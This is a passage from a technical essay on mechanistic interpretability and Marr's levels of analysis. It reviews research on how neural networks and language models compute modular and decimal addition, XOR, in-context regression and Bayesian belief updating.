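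The side-effect explanation therefore looks more likely. An experiment could test it by adding several more evenly wrapped lines of prose after the marker, then putting a second "@@" in the line that Haiku has to break. If Haiku's line breaking depends on the kind of document it infers, the extra lines should make a diff less plausible, and the second "@@" should disrupt it little. If the heads respond to the marker whatever surrounds it, the second one should be about as disruptive as the first.

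## Addition in small networks and in language models

An experimenter can avoid arguments over which function lies behind a network's behaviour by choosing one function and training the network only on that. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37.

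The inputs are the 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, few enough to print the whole lookup table. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

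### How the network adds 100 and 50

The trained network represents each number as a point on each of five main circles, which differ in how far apart they place neighbouring numbers. The circle with frequency 14 places 1 at 14/113 of a full turn, 2 at 28/113, and so on, going round many times. This puts 100 at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. The two angles add to 210.3 degrees, which is the position of 37.

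The network can't add the angles directly, because it stores only their sines and cosines. It relies on an identity from school trigonometry instead:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

$$(-0.77)(0.34) - (0.64)(0.94) \approx -0.86 \approx \cos 210.3^\circ$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches the total:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

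Here a and b are the inputs, and k runs over the five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One circle wouldn't be reliable enough, because at frequency 14 the right answer, 37, scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle, 29 and 45, score 0.998. At frequency 35, 29 and 45 are almost opposite 37 and score −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets a total of 5, and 29 and 45 get about 1.4 each.

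With a suitable weight for each circle, this formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five improved them.

### A reason supplied by the experimenters

The network's function is specified exactly, but the reason it is the right function is weak. Addition is right because Nanda and colleagues scored the network's answers against sums, and subtraction would have been right if they had scored them against differences. A cash register has a reason to add because shops need totals, but nobody outside the experiment needs this network's answers.

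The error requirement can't be applied to the trained network, because no pair of numbers is ambiguous and a network with perfect accuracy makes no errors to examine. The errors it made earlier in training were on pairs it hadn't seen. In one sense, the training data left the answers to those pairs open, since a table with the right answers for the 30 per cent of pairs it was trained on and random answers for the rest would have fitted the data equally well.

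Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, seems to have moved the network from memorised answers to addition. The circular procedure needs smaller weights than memorising does, and networks trained without weight decay or something like it never made the change. This explains what caused the network to add the unseen pairs, but not why adding them is correct, which still depends on what the experimenters intended.

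### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some use a different procedure. They call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the clock and the new one the pizza. Both kinds of network get every sum right.

A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then it averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. For a single circle, with w standing for 2πk/59, the scores are:

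$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10.

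A complete pizza network avoids these failures by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers. This matches Marr's expectation that different algorithms would fail in different ways.

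The damaged pizza network's errors are evidence about its algorithm, not about the function it computes. The sum 1 + 7 is no more ambiguous than any other, but the midpoint of 1 and 7 is ambiguous because averaging discards the two numbers' positions. Someone who saw only the errors could wrongly conclude that the problem itself is ambiguous.

The procedure a network learns depends on its design. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza needs only absolute values. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened the attention in their networks, the networks switched from clocks to pizzas. Many networks learned neither, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

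*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly equal intervals, and only one number fits every group. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. Frequency 14 barely separates 37 from 29 and 45, but frequency 35 rules out those two. Whether these networks use one algorithm or several therefore depends on how much detail a description includes, but they all compute the same function.

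### Why the features are periodic

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks prefer procedures like these to others that would add equally well. Their answer concerns the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the pair where that lead is smallest:

$$\text{margin} = \min_{a,b}\Big[\text{score}(a+b) - \max_{c \ne a+b}\text{score}(c)\Big]$$

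A network can increase its margin by enlarging its weights, so margins can be compared fairly only when the overall size of the weights is fixed. Training with a very small penalty on large weights pushes a network towards the largest margin possible for weights of a given overall size. Morwani and colleagues proved that, in a certain kind of network, only periodic features achieve that margin. In a network that achieves it, each neuron responds to a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

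The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, trained on every pair, with weight size measured in an unusual way. Nanda and colleagues' transformer met none of these conditions and used five frequencies where the theorem would require 56. Morwani and colleagues also trained a network with a more common type of neuron and a standard penalty on weight size, and most of its neurons came close to using a single frequency. The theorem therefore plausibly explains why the features are periodic, but not how many frequencies a network uses.

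This is the kind of optimality proof Marr hoped for, but it shows only that a way of adding is optimal. Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that gets every sum right without such features, but with a smaller margin. Both networks compute the same function, so the margin is a reason for the procedure, not for the function. The efficiency of Claude 3.5 Haiku's curved character count is likewise a reason only for the procedure. The same proof method works for other tasks, such as deciding whether a set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones.

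### Sums in ordinary language models

Language models learn to add without anyone choosing addition for them, so the reason addition is the right function has to come from text. People who write "36 + 59 =" nearly always write 95 next. As with wrapped text, this reason rules out rival functions. The domain has to be specified, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, and joining the characters "1" and "1" in a computer program gives 11. For ordinary decimal sums, the function is clear, and the disagreement is about how models compute it.

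Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers are enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91 per cent of those neurons follow a recognisable rule. One neuron, for example, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Each adds a little to the right answer's score. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where their rule applied.

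Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a method closer to the clock in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched out like a spring, so each number has both an angle and a height. The models combine the helices for the two inputs into a helix for their sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found two paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit. For 36 + 59, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate is 92, the nearest such answer is 95.

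These accounts make overlapping predictions about errors. In Haiku, a rough estimate that is off by more than 5 should give an answer that is wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59. A helix would produce the same error if one of its circles repeated every ten numbers and the model computed the wrong height. A bag of heuristics predicts that wrong answers will usually satisfy most of the same rules as the right answer. The answer 85 also fits this prediction because, like 95, it is odd and ends in 5.

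A better test would compare sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 with sums of numbers ending in 7 and 8, since both totals end in 5. If the model looks up each pair of digits separately, it could often get one kind wrong and rarely the other. If it uses only the clock, the score depends only on the total, so it should get 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 wrong about equally often.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. More heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had first suspected that too few did. The heuristics' total support for the right answer was slightly lower when the model was wrong. This difference is almost true by definition, because a model answers wrongly when the right answer's score is too low. Predicting from the heuristics which wrong answer the model will give would be more informative.

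Accuracy scores from these studies are mostly of historical interest. GPT-J, one of the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, got 80.5 per cent of two-digit sums right, according to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. Newer models make mistakes mainly on much longer numbers.

### Carrying at the wrong moment

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, but the types of error are still informative. Two types made up 87.9 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5:

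- Misalignment: the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three digits, perhaps because of how it splits numbers into tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually shifted it by one.
- Close carries: the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For 10 + 19, for example, it might give an answer in the thirties.

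The close-carry errors look like independent slips. If a model makes one with probability p at each borderline column, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability:

$$P(\text{no slips}) = (1-p)^n$$

Adding two random 100-digit numbers involves about 19 borderline columns. A model that got 1 per cent of these columns wrong would get about one in six such sums wrong, even if it made no other errors.

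Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, attribute errors with carries to the fact that models write numbers from left to right. A model therefore has to choose the hundreds digit before it has written the tens. They argue that models look only one column ahead to see whether there will be a carry. This usually works, but it can fail when the digits in that column add up to 9, because the carry then depends on the column after it. In both 142 + 255 = 397 and 147 + 255 = 402, the tens add up to 9, so the units determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

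Adding more numbers makes this worse. With two numbers, a column can receive at most 1 from the column to its right, so it is uncertain only when its digits add up to 9. With four numbers, it can receive up to 3, so it is uncertain whenever its digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues did find that models do much worse with several numbers than with two.

Each of these sums has one correct answer, and is uncertain only for a procedure that hasn't looked far enough ahead, much as the midpoint in the pizza algorithm is ambiguous only after averaging. Like Haiku's errors with "@@", the models' errors on these sums have a lower-level explanation. They fit a procedure for adding that goes wrong in particular columns, so they are better evidence that the models compute addition than that they don't.

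The lookahead explanation could still be wrong or incomplete. Bie and colleagues' close carries include columns such as 5 + 5, which always produce a carry, so looking one column ahead should be enough. If models fail on these columns as often as on columns that add up to 9, some of the errors must have another cause.

### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

Before writing *Vision*, Marr (1977) considered whether every problem has a clean computational theory, and distinguished two types of theory. A Type 1 theory states what a process computes and why, separately from any algorithm. A Type 2 theory is for problems that many processes solve by acting together, where their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr gave protein folding as a likely example. Only a few of the forces on the molecule matter at any moment, but which ones matter changes over time, so a theory that leaves most of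 them out will fail.

Marr warned that a researcher who builds a large, clumsy program may never notice the simple theory hidden inside it, but also that a simple theory can seem to explain something that has no simple explanation. For example, Julesz had proposed that people can distinguish two textures only if certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. The theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found exceptions, and Marr thought the real explanation was an untidy set of processes that group marks together.

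Decimal addition is as clear a case as any of a problem with a Type 1 theory. The bag of heuristics doesn't change that, because a messy algorithm can solve a well-defined problem. The heuristics also make sense only as ways to add and subtract. For example, a neuron that makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely is useful because it is active when the right answer lies in that range.

However, Julesz's theory shows how a clean function can predict most of a system's behaviour and still only approximate what the system does. When a model gets a sum wrong, addition doesn't predict which wrong answer it will give; only a description of the model's processes could. Marr thought a Type 2 theory was interesting only if it performed well, since that might be its only virtue. For a theory of a language model, performing well should include reproducing the model's mistakes, which the heuristics haven't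 yet done.

They may not be the simplest description either. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, and the two accounts may partly describe the same thing. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers could be taking its input from a circular representation that repeats every two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the neurons into categories that people easily recognise, which could hide a simpler pattern.

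In a footnote, Marr described the two types as the ends of a spectrum. Modular addition in a small network is close to the Type 1 end, because the function accounts for every answer and a short formula describes the procedure. Addition in language models seems to fall in between. A Type 1 theory explains why the processes are useful, but predicting particular mistakes requires the details of the processes.

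### Many circuits for one function

The two accounts of GPT-J could also both pass the usual tests and yet be incompatible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how easily this happens in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

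They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR:

$$(A \text{ or } B)\ \text{and not}\ (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B)\ \text{or}\ (B \text{ and not } A)$$

They found 159 ways to match the steps of these two algorithms to neurons in the network, including some for each algorithm. In every one, changing the neurons had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted, so the same network passed the same causal test for both algorithms.

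Larger networks generally had more explanations, but networks that learned several functions at once had fewer. The second result is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many things. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

XOR is an unusually weak test, because its lookup table has only four rows. Zhong and colleagues had much more evidence for telling algorithms apart. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in their network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also distinguished between algorithms. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number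 from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each procedure. By comparing the transformers' internal activity, they clearly separated the procedures that sort the list from those that count its entries. However, unlike researchers who study a trained language model, they knew which procedure each transformer used.

These results weaken algorithmic claims more than computational-level ones. All 85 circuits compute XOR, so a researcher can be sure of the function without knowing which circuit the network uses. But the results also expose a weakness in Mechanistic Validity's formal conditions, which require "the circuit" to approximate the function. If many circuits do so, meeting that condition doesn't show that a researcher has found the parts the network relies on.

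It is also easier to show that two small networks compute the same function than to show this for two language models. Clock and Pizza networks agree on all 3,481 pairs of whole numbers below 59, which are all their possible inputs. Nobody can check decimal sums of every length. Two language models that agree on every three-digit sum may use procedures that fail at different lengths, in which case they compute the same function only if the domain is limited to three-digit sums.

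## Transformers trained on data with a known best predictor

Researchers can train a transformer on random data from a process they wrote themselves. This gives them full control, as in experiments with modular addition, and also ambiguous inputs, which those experiments lack. They can then derive the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected loss given that process, and compare it with the network input by input.

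Knowing the best predictor makes a network's errors much easier to judge. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, someone who knows this and always guesses heads will still be wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and no predictor can expect to do better. But a network that gives heads a probability of 60 per cent has made an avoidable error, which the experimenter can measure. The two kinds of error can't be separated so cleanly for natural text, because nobody can write down the process that produces it.

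### Regression from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. One proposed explanation is that the model does Bayesian inference, treating the examples as evidence about which task it faces. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

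Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs of an input x, which is also a list of eight numbers, and an output y:

$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. During training, w came from a fixed set of M tasks, which the experimenters had drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They then tested the network on new tasks from the same distribution.

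The best predictor for the training tasks weights each one by how well it fits the examples so far, and averages them:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

This is the memorising predictor, since it needs a stored copy of every training task. The best predictor for all tasks from the bell curve is ridge regression:

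$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimated weights towards zero. This penalty matters most when there are few examples.

Suppose each task is a single number and the only training tasks are 1 and −1. The prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The memorising predictor gives the tasks weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so its estimate is 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4. If the true number is 0.5, further examples will bring the ridge regression estimate closer to it, but the memorising predictor's estimate will approach 1, because 0.5 isn't one of the training tasks.

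### More tasks, less memorising

With up to 64 training tasks, the network performed like the memorising predictor, so it did well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, further training on the same tasks pushed the network back towards memorising, as one would expect, but above it, further training made the network more like ridge regression. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

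This is surprising because training rewarded accuracy only on the training tasks, where the memorising predictor is the best possible. Above the threshold, the network did well on new tasks, but its training loss was higher than the memorising predictor's. The training data also contained plenty of evidence that the list of tasks was finite. In the standard training run, a network with 32,768 tasks was trained on each one about 4,000 times, always with fresh inputs and noise. Raventós and colleagues therefore called the behaviour non-Bayesian, meaning that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot explain it.

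To test whether the network had memorised the tasks only roughly, the researchers blurred the memorising predictor's memory by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar tasks. The network still did better, even against the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. Its capacity played some part, since making the small network larger raised its threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold.

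Unlike in the other cases, the functions here are exact and each is proven optimal. But the proofs don't establish which problem the network has to solve. Ridge regression is slightly wrong if the problem is to predict the training data. It is right for predicting any task drawn from the normal distribution, but the network was never scored on that.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that the network's behaviour is Bayesian after all once we include a penalty for complexity. They draw on rational analysis, which cognitive scientists use to explain behaviour as the best adaptation to an environment given the learner's limits.

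They trained transformers on regression, on classifying noisy items, and on drawing balls from urns. In the urn problem, every sequence comes from one of D training urns. The memorising predictor infers which of those urns the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor, which corresponds to ridge regression in the regression task, only counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count. If six of the first ten balls are red and there are eight colours, it gives red a probability of 7/18 (39 per cent).

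Their theory treats the network as a mixture of the two predictors. If p is the share of the memorising predictor, then:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K_\beta$$

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage on the training data. ΔK is its extra complexity, which they estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor's compressed file has to list every task, so it grows as tasks are added. α, β and γ are free parameters. β sets how heavily complexity counts, and α and γ set how quickly evidence builds up.

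Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later the evidence for memorising builds up, and the network may switch to memorising. This explains transient generalisation, in which a network learns to handle new tasks and then loses the ability. With enough training tasks, the switch would take longer than anyone trains a network.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the theory's three numbers on some of the conditions in each set of 11 training runs and predicted the rest. On average, the theory accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions on regression. The rank correlation was 0.97 on the urns, and agreement on classification was 92 per cent.

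It also predicts when the switch should come:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K_\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the training needed. The time to the switch should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. It did, although the last two switches observed did not fit the predicted curve.

However, that test used a learning rate that fell during training, chosen because it made the networks follow the theory more closely. With a constant rate, the move towards memorising tended to stop partway, which the theory doesn't predict. In regression, the falling rate fixed this when the learning rate first warmed up over 500 steps, but not when it warmed up over 5,000.

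Wurgaft and colleagues made another repair by hand. In 3 of the 72 conditions, all of them classification, networks memorised small sets of items more readily than the theory predicted, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those conditions only. They disclose this openly and it affects few conditions, but a critic of this kind of theory would worry about such an adjustment.

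Wurgaft and colleagues also say they have refuted the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression, which overstates their result. Their measure is relative, and it rose because the networks approached the memorising predictor faster than they approached ridge regression. They were still getting closer to both. What would happen with unlimited training remains open.

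### A race between circuits

Networks might shift from memorising to generalising for reasons unrelated to which predicts better. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, processes in which the current state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. They compared each network with four Bayesian predictors, two that memorise the chains and two that generalise. In each pair, one predictor uses only how often each state occurs, while the other uses which state follows which.

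The best generalising predictor depends on an induction circuit, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This circuit took about the same amount of training to form however many chains there were. With few chains, the network memorised them before the circuit could form. With more, the circuit formed first and memorising replaced it later, after a delay that grew like this:

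$$\text{delay} \propto \frac{1}{(K^* - K)^2}$$

Halving the distance to K* quadruples the delay. Gibson and colleagues think the network can no longer store and retrieve the chains reliably above K*, so it keeps generalising forever.

On the rational account, the model always switches to memorising eventually, so long as memorising has any advantage on the training data. Gibson and colleagues instead predict that above a definite number of chains, K*, the model never switches, even though memorising would still lower the loss. Long training runs on either side of K* would help to decide between the two accounts, though a very late switch is hard to distinguish from no switch at all.

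The two accounts may be less different than they seem. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the order in which a model learns the general and specialised solutions for documents written from D topics with a vocabulary of K words. The general solution requires estimating about K² numbers, regardless of the number of topics, while the specialised one requires about D × K. With enough topics, the general solution therefore needs less data and is learned first, and the specialised one replaces it later. A "simple" predictor would then be one that takes little data to learn. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gets a similar contrast from the dynamics of training alone. With 10 tasks, the loss on new data rose during training, and with 100 it fell steadily.

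If the training dynamics already predict everything the rational account does, calling the outcome rational adds little. The account would add more by predicting the behaviour of networks whose training dynamics nobody has worked out, and it roughly does this by fitting three different problems.

The theory also has to include the right candidate predictors, because it can't predict one it leaves out. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a network trained on a task that it could solve either from memory or from the context ended up using an unexpected combination of the two.

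### Beliefs behind the predictions

Two predictors can also give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a task has two weights, and the only example is x = (1, 1) with y = 1. The weights must add up to about 1. Someone who expects moderate weights will guess that both are near 0.5. Someone who expects most weights to be zero will guess that one is near 1 and the other near 0, without knowing which. Averaged over the possibilities, both estimate (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the input (1, −1), even though the second person is nearly certain that the answer won't be 0.

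Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use a similar example to argue that comparing predictions is a fragile test. If the function outputs only single numbers, a lookup table records no difference between the two people in the example. Aswadi and colleagues instead have the network continue a sequence many times and look at the spread of the results. After 32 coin flips with five heads, a Bayesian who started with every bias equally likely would put the chance of heads at about 18 per cent, with a known spread around that figure. A trained transformer's continuations closely matched this spread. Measuring beliefs this way also showed the task threshold and transient generalisation, so those findings don't depend on comparing predictions.

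Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied continuations to large language models. Their test is for data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin. It relies on what mathematicians call the martingale property:

$$P(z_{n+1} = z \mid \text{data}) = P(z_{n+k} = z \mid \text{data})$$

If a model is given 50 coin flips and assigns heads a probability of 30 per cent on the next one, then across many continuations that it generates, the hundredth flip should also be heads 30 per cent of the time. The generated flips in between contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction.

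The models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4, all long since replaced. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

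They had allowed for occasional departures from Bayesian behaviour. A model with a 1 per cent chance of departing at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 25 flips, and a 63 per cent chance in 100 flips. The failures over 100 flips are therefore less damaging than those on the bell curve, which occurred within 50 steps.

A better objection is that the test assumes the order of the flips doesn't matter. A list of zeros and ones on a web page might follow a pattern or drift over time. A good predictor of text should give those possibilities some weight, so its forecast for the hundredth flip can properly differ from its forecast for the next one. Failing the test therefore rules out only Bayesian inference that assumes the order doesn't matter. But anyone who raises this objection should show that lists in the training text drift the way the model's continuations do.

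*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concedes that the failures refute an exact match with Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model can fail and still stay close to a Bayesian predictor on average. Closeness is measured by comparing the total negative log probability that each gives to the data. Measuring the difference is an improvement on asking whether the match is exact, as long as researchers set the threshold for a close match beforehand.

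The transformer architecture seems capable of the calculation. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra report in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) that small transformers matched exact Bayesian answers to within about a thousandth of a bit, on problems whose answers they could not have memorised. MLPs of the same capacity were worse by orders of magnitude. The large models' failures are therefore probably due more to their training data than to their architecture.

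### Updating a belief about a hidden state

In the regression problem, the hidden task stays fixed throughout the prompt, but in a hidden Markov process, the state to infer keeps changing. The process moves between hidden states, and at each step it outputs a token that gives some evidence about the current one.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a process with three states, each matched to one of three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then outputs the token matched to its current state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

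The best predictor keeps a belief b, a list of the probabilities of the three states. When it sees token x, it updates the belief like this:

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and outputs x. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new belief sums to 1.

Suppose the belief starts out even and the first token is A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the calculation is:

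$$b\,T^{(B)} = (0.058,\ 0.097,\ 0.009), \qquad b' = (0.36,\ 0.59,\ 0.05)$$

The three numbers on the left add up to 0.163, which was the probability of seeing a B. The B state is now the most likely, but the earlier A still affects the probabilities because the process rarely changes state.

This reason applies to only one function, unlike the reasons behind most of the circuits in GPT-2. Any predictor whose probabilities differ from those the formula implies will have a higher expected loss on this process.

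### Triangles inside the network

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Plotting the belief after every possible sequence of tokens gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from the process, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activity to the correct beliefs. The map's output reproduced the fractal.

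When the beliefs were shuffled among the sequences, the fitted linear map put every point near the centre of the triangle, so having 64 dimensions to fit was not enough by itself to produce the pattern. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent, and the pattern emerged gradually during training.

A second process outputs two random bits and then their exclusive or. The first bit of each group doesn't help predict the second, so a network that represented only what it needed to predict the next token could discard it at that point, even though it is needed to predict the third. In the trained network, distances between the representations of different contexts matched the distances between correct beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). This information was spread across the layers, and no single layer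 contained all of it.

Much of this result is about the algorithm rather than the function computed. A network can map contexts to the right next-token probabilities without laying out its beliefs in a triangle. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly, yet no linear map recovers the beliefs from it. They also acknowledge that they showed only that their trained network represents the beliefs, and did not test whether it updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

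### How attention gets there

The formula is awkward for a transformer. Each update needs the result of the one before, while an attention head reads all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what it finds. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best belief would be if each token could contribute only a separate correction:

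$$\text{belief} = P(S) + \sum_s \big[P(S \mid z_s) - P(S)\big]$$

P(S) is the belief before any evidence, and each term in the sum is the change that one token would make on its own. For A followed by B in the process above, the formula gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14) instead of the correct (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The numbers still add up to 1, but one is negative, so they can't all be probabilities.

In one-layer transformers, the activity after attention formed the pattern that this sum predicts, and the MLP then transformed it into the pattern of correct beliefs. The match was close when each state output its own letter between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, but worse outside that range, where the process used by Shai and colleagues lies.

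The theory also gives the rate at which a token's influence should fade. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability x, the influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step, and the attention weights shrank at about this rate. Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed the fading before they derived it, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

Processes that change state often provided a better test. When x is 0.5, the process never stays in the same state, and the factor is −0.5. An A is then evidence against the A state one step later, evidence for it two steps later, and so on. A single head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. As expected, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well, while networks with two heads matched the theory.

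The architecture therefore changes only how the network computes the answer when there are two heads, but with one head it also changes which function the network computes. Some details remain unexplained, such as why the codes for tokens in the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Language is much more complex than a three-state process. A belief about everything that could matter to a long text would need far more dimensions than a network has. Networks may use fewer dimensions by splitting the problem into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers trained on several hidden processes at once represented a separate belief about each. For five independent three-state processes, a joint belief needs 243 numbers, one for each joint state, while five separate beliefs need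 only 15.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, repeated the experiment with more realistic text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activity in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea trained a small transformer on the resulting text alone, and could still calculate the ideal belief about which direction was active.

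A linear map from the small transformer's activity accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in this belief. It accounted for 41 per cent in a control model trained on text with the same eight directions, but where any direction could change to any other. Most of the result therefore requires only recognising eight styles of writing, and the remaining 8 percentage points are the evidence that the transformer had learned which changes were possible. The two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first change, where knowledge of the ring doesn't help, and this gives the interpretation some support.

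### When limits save a theory too easily

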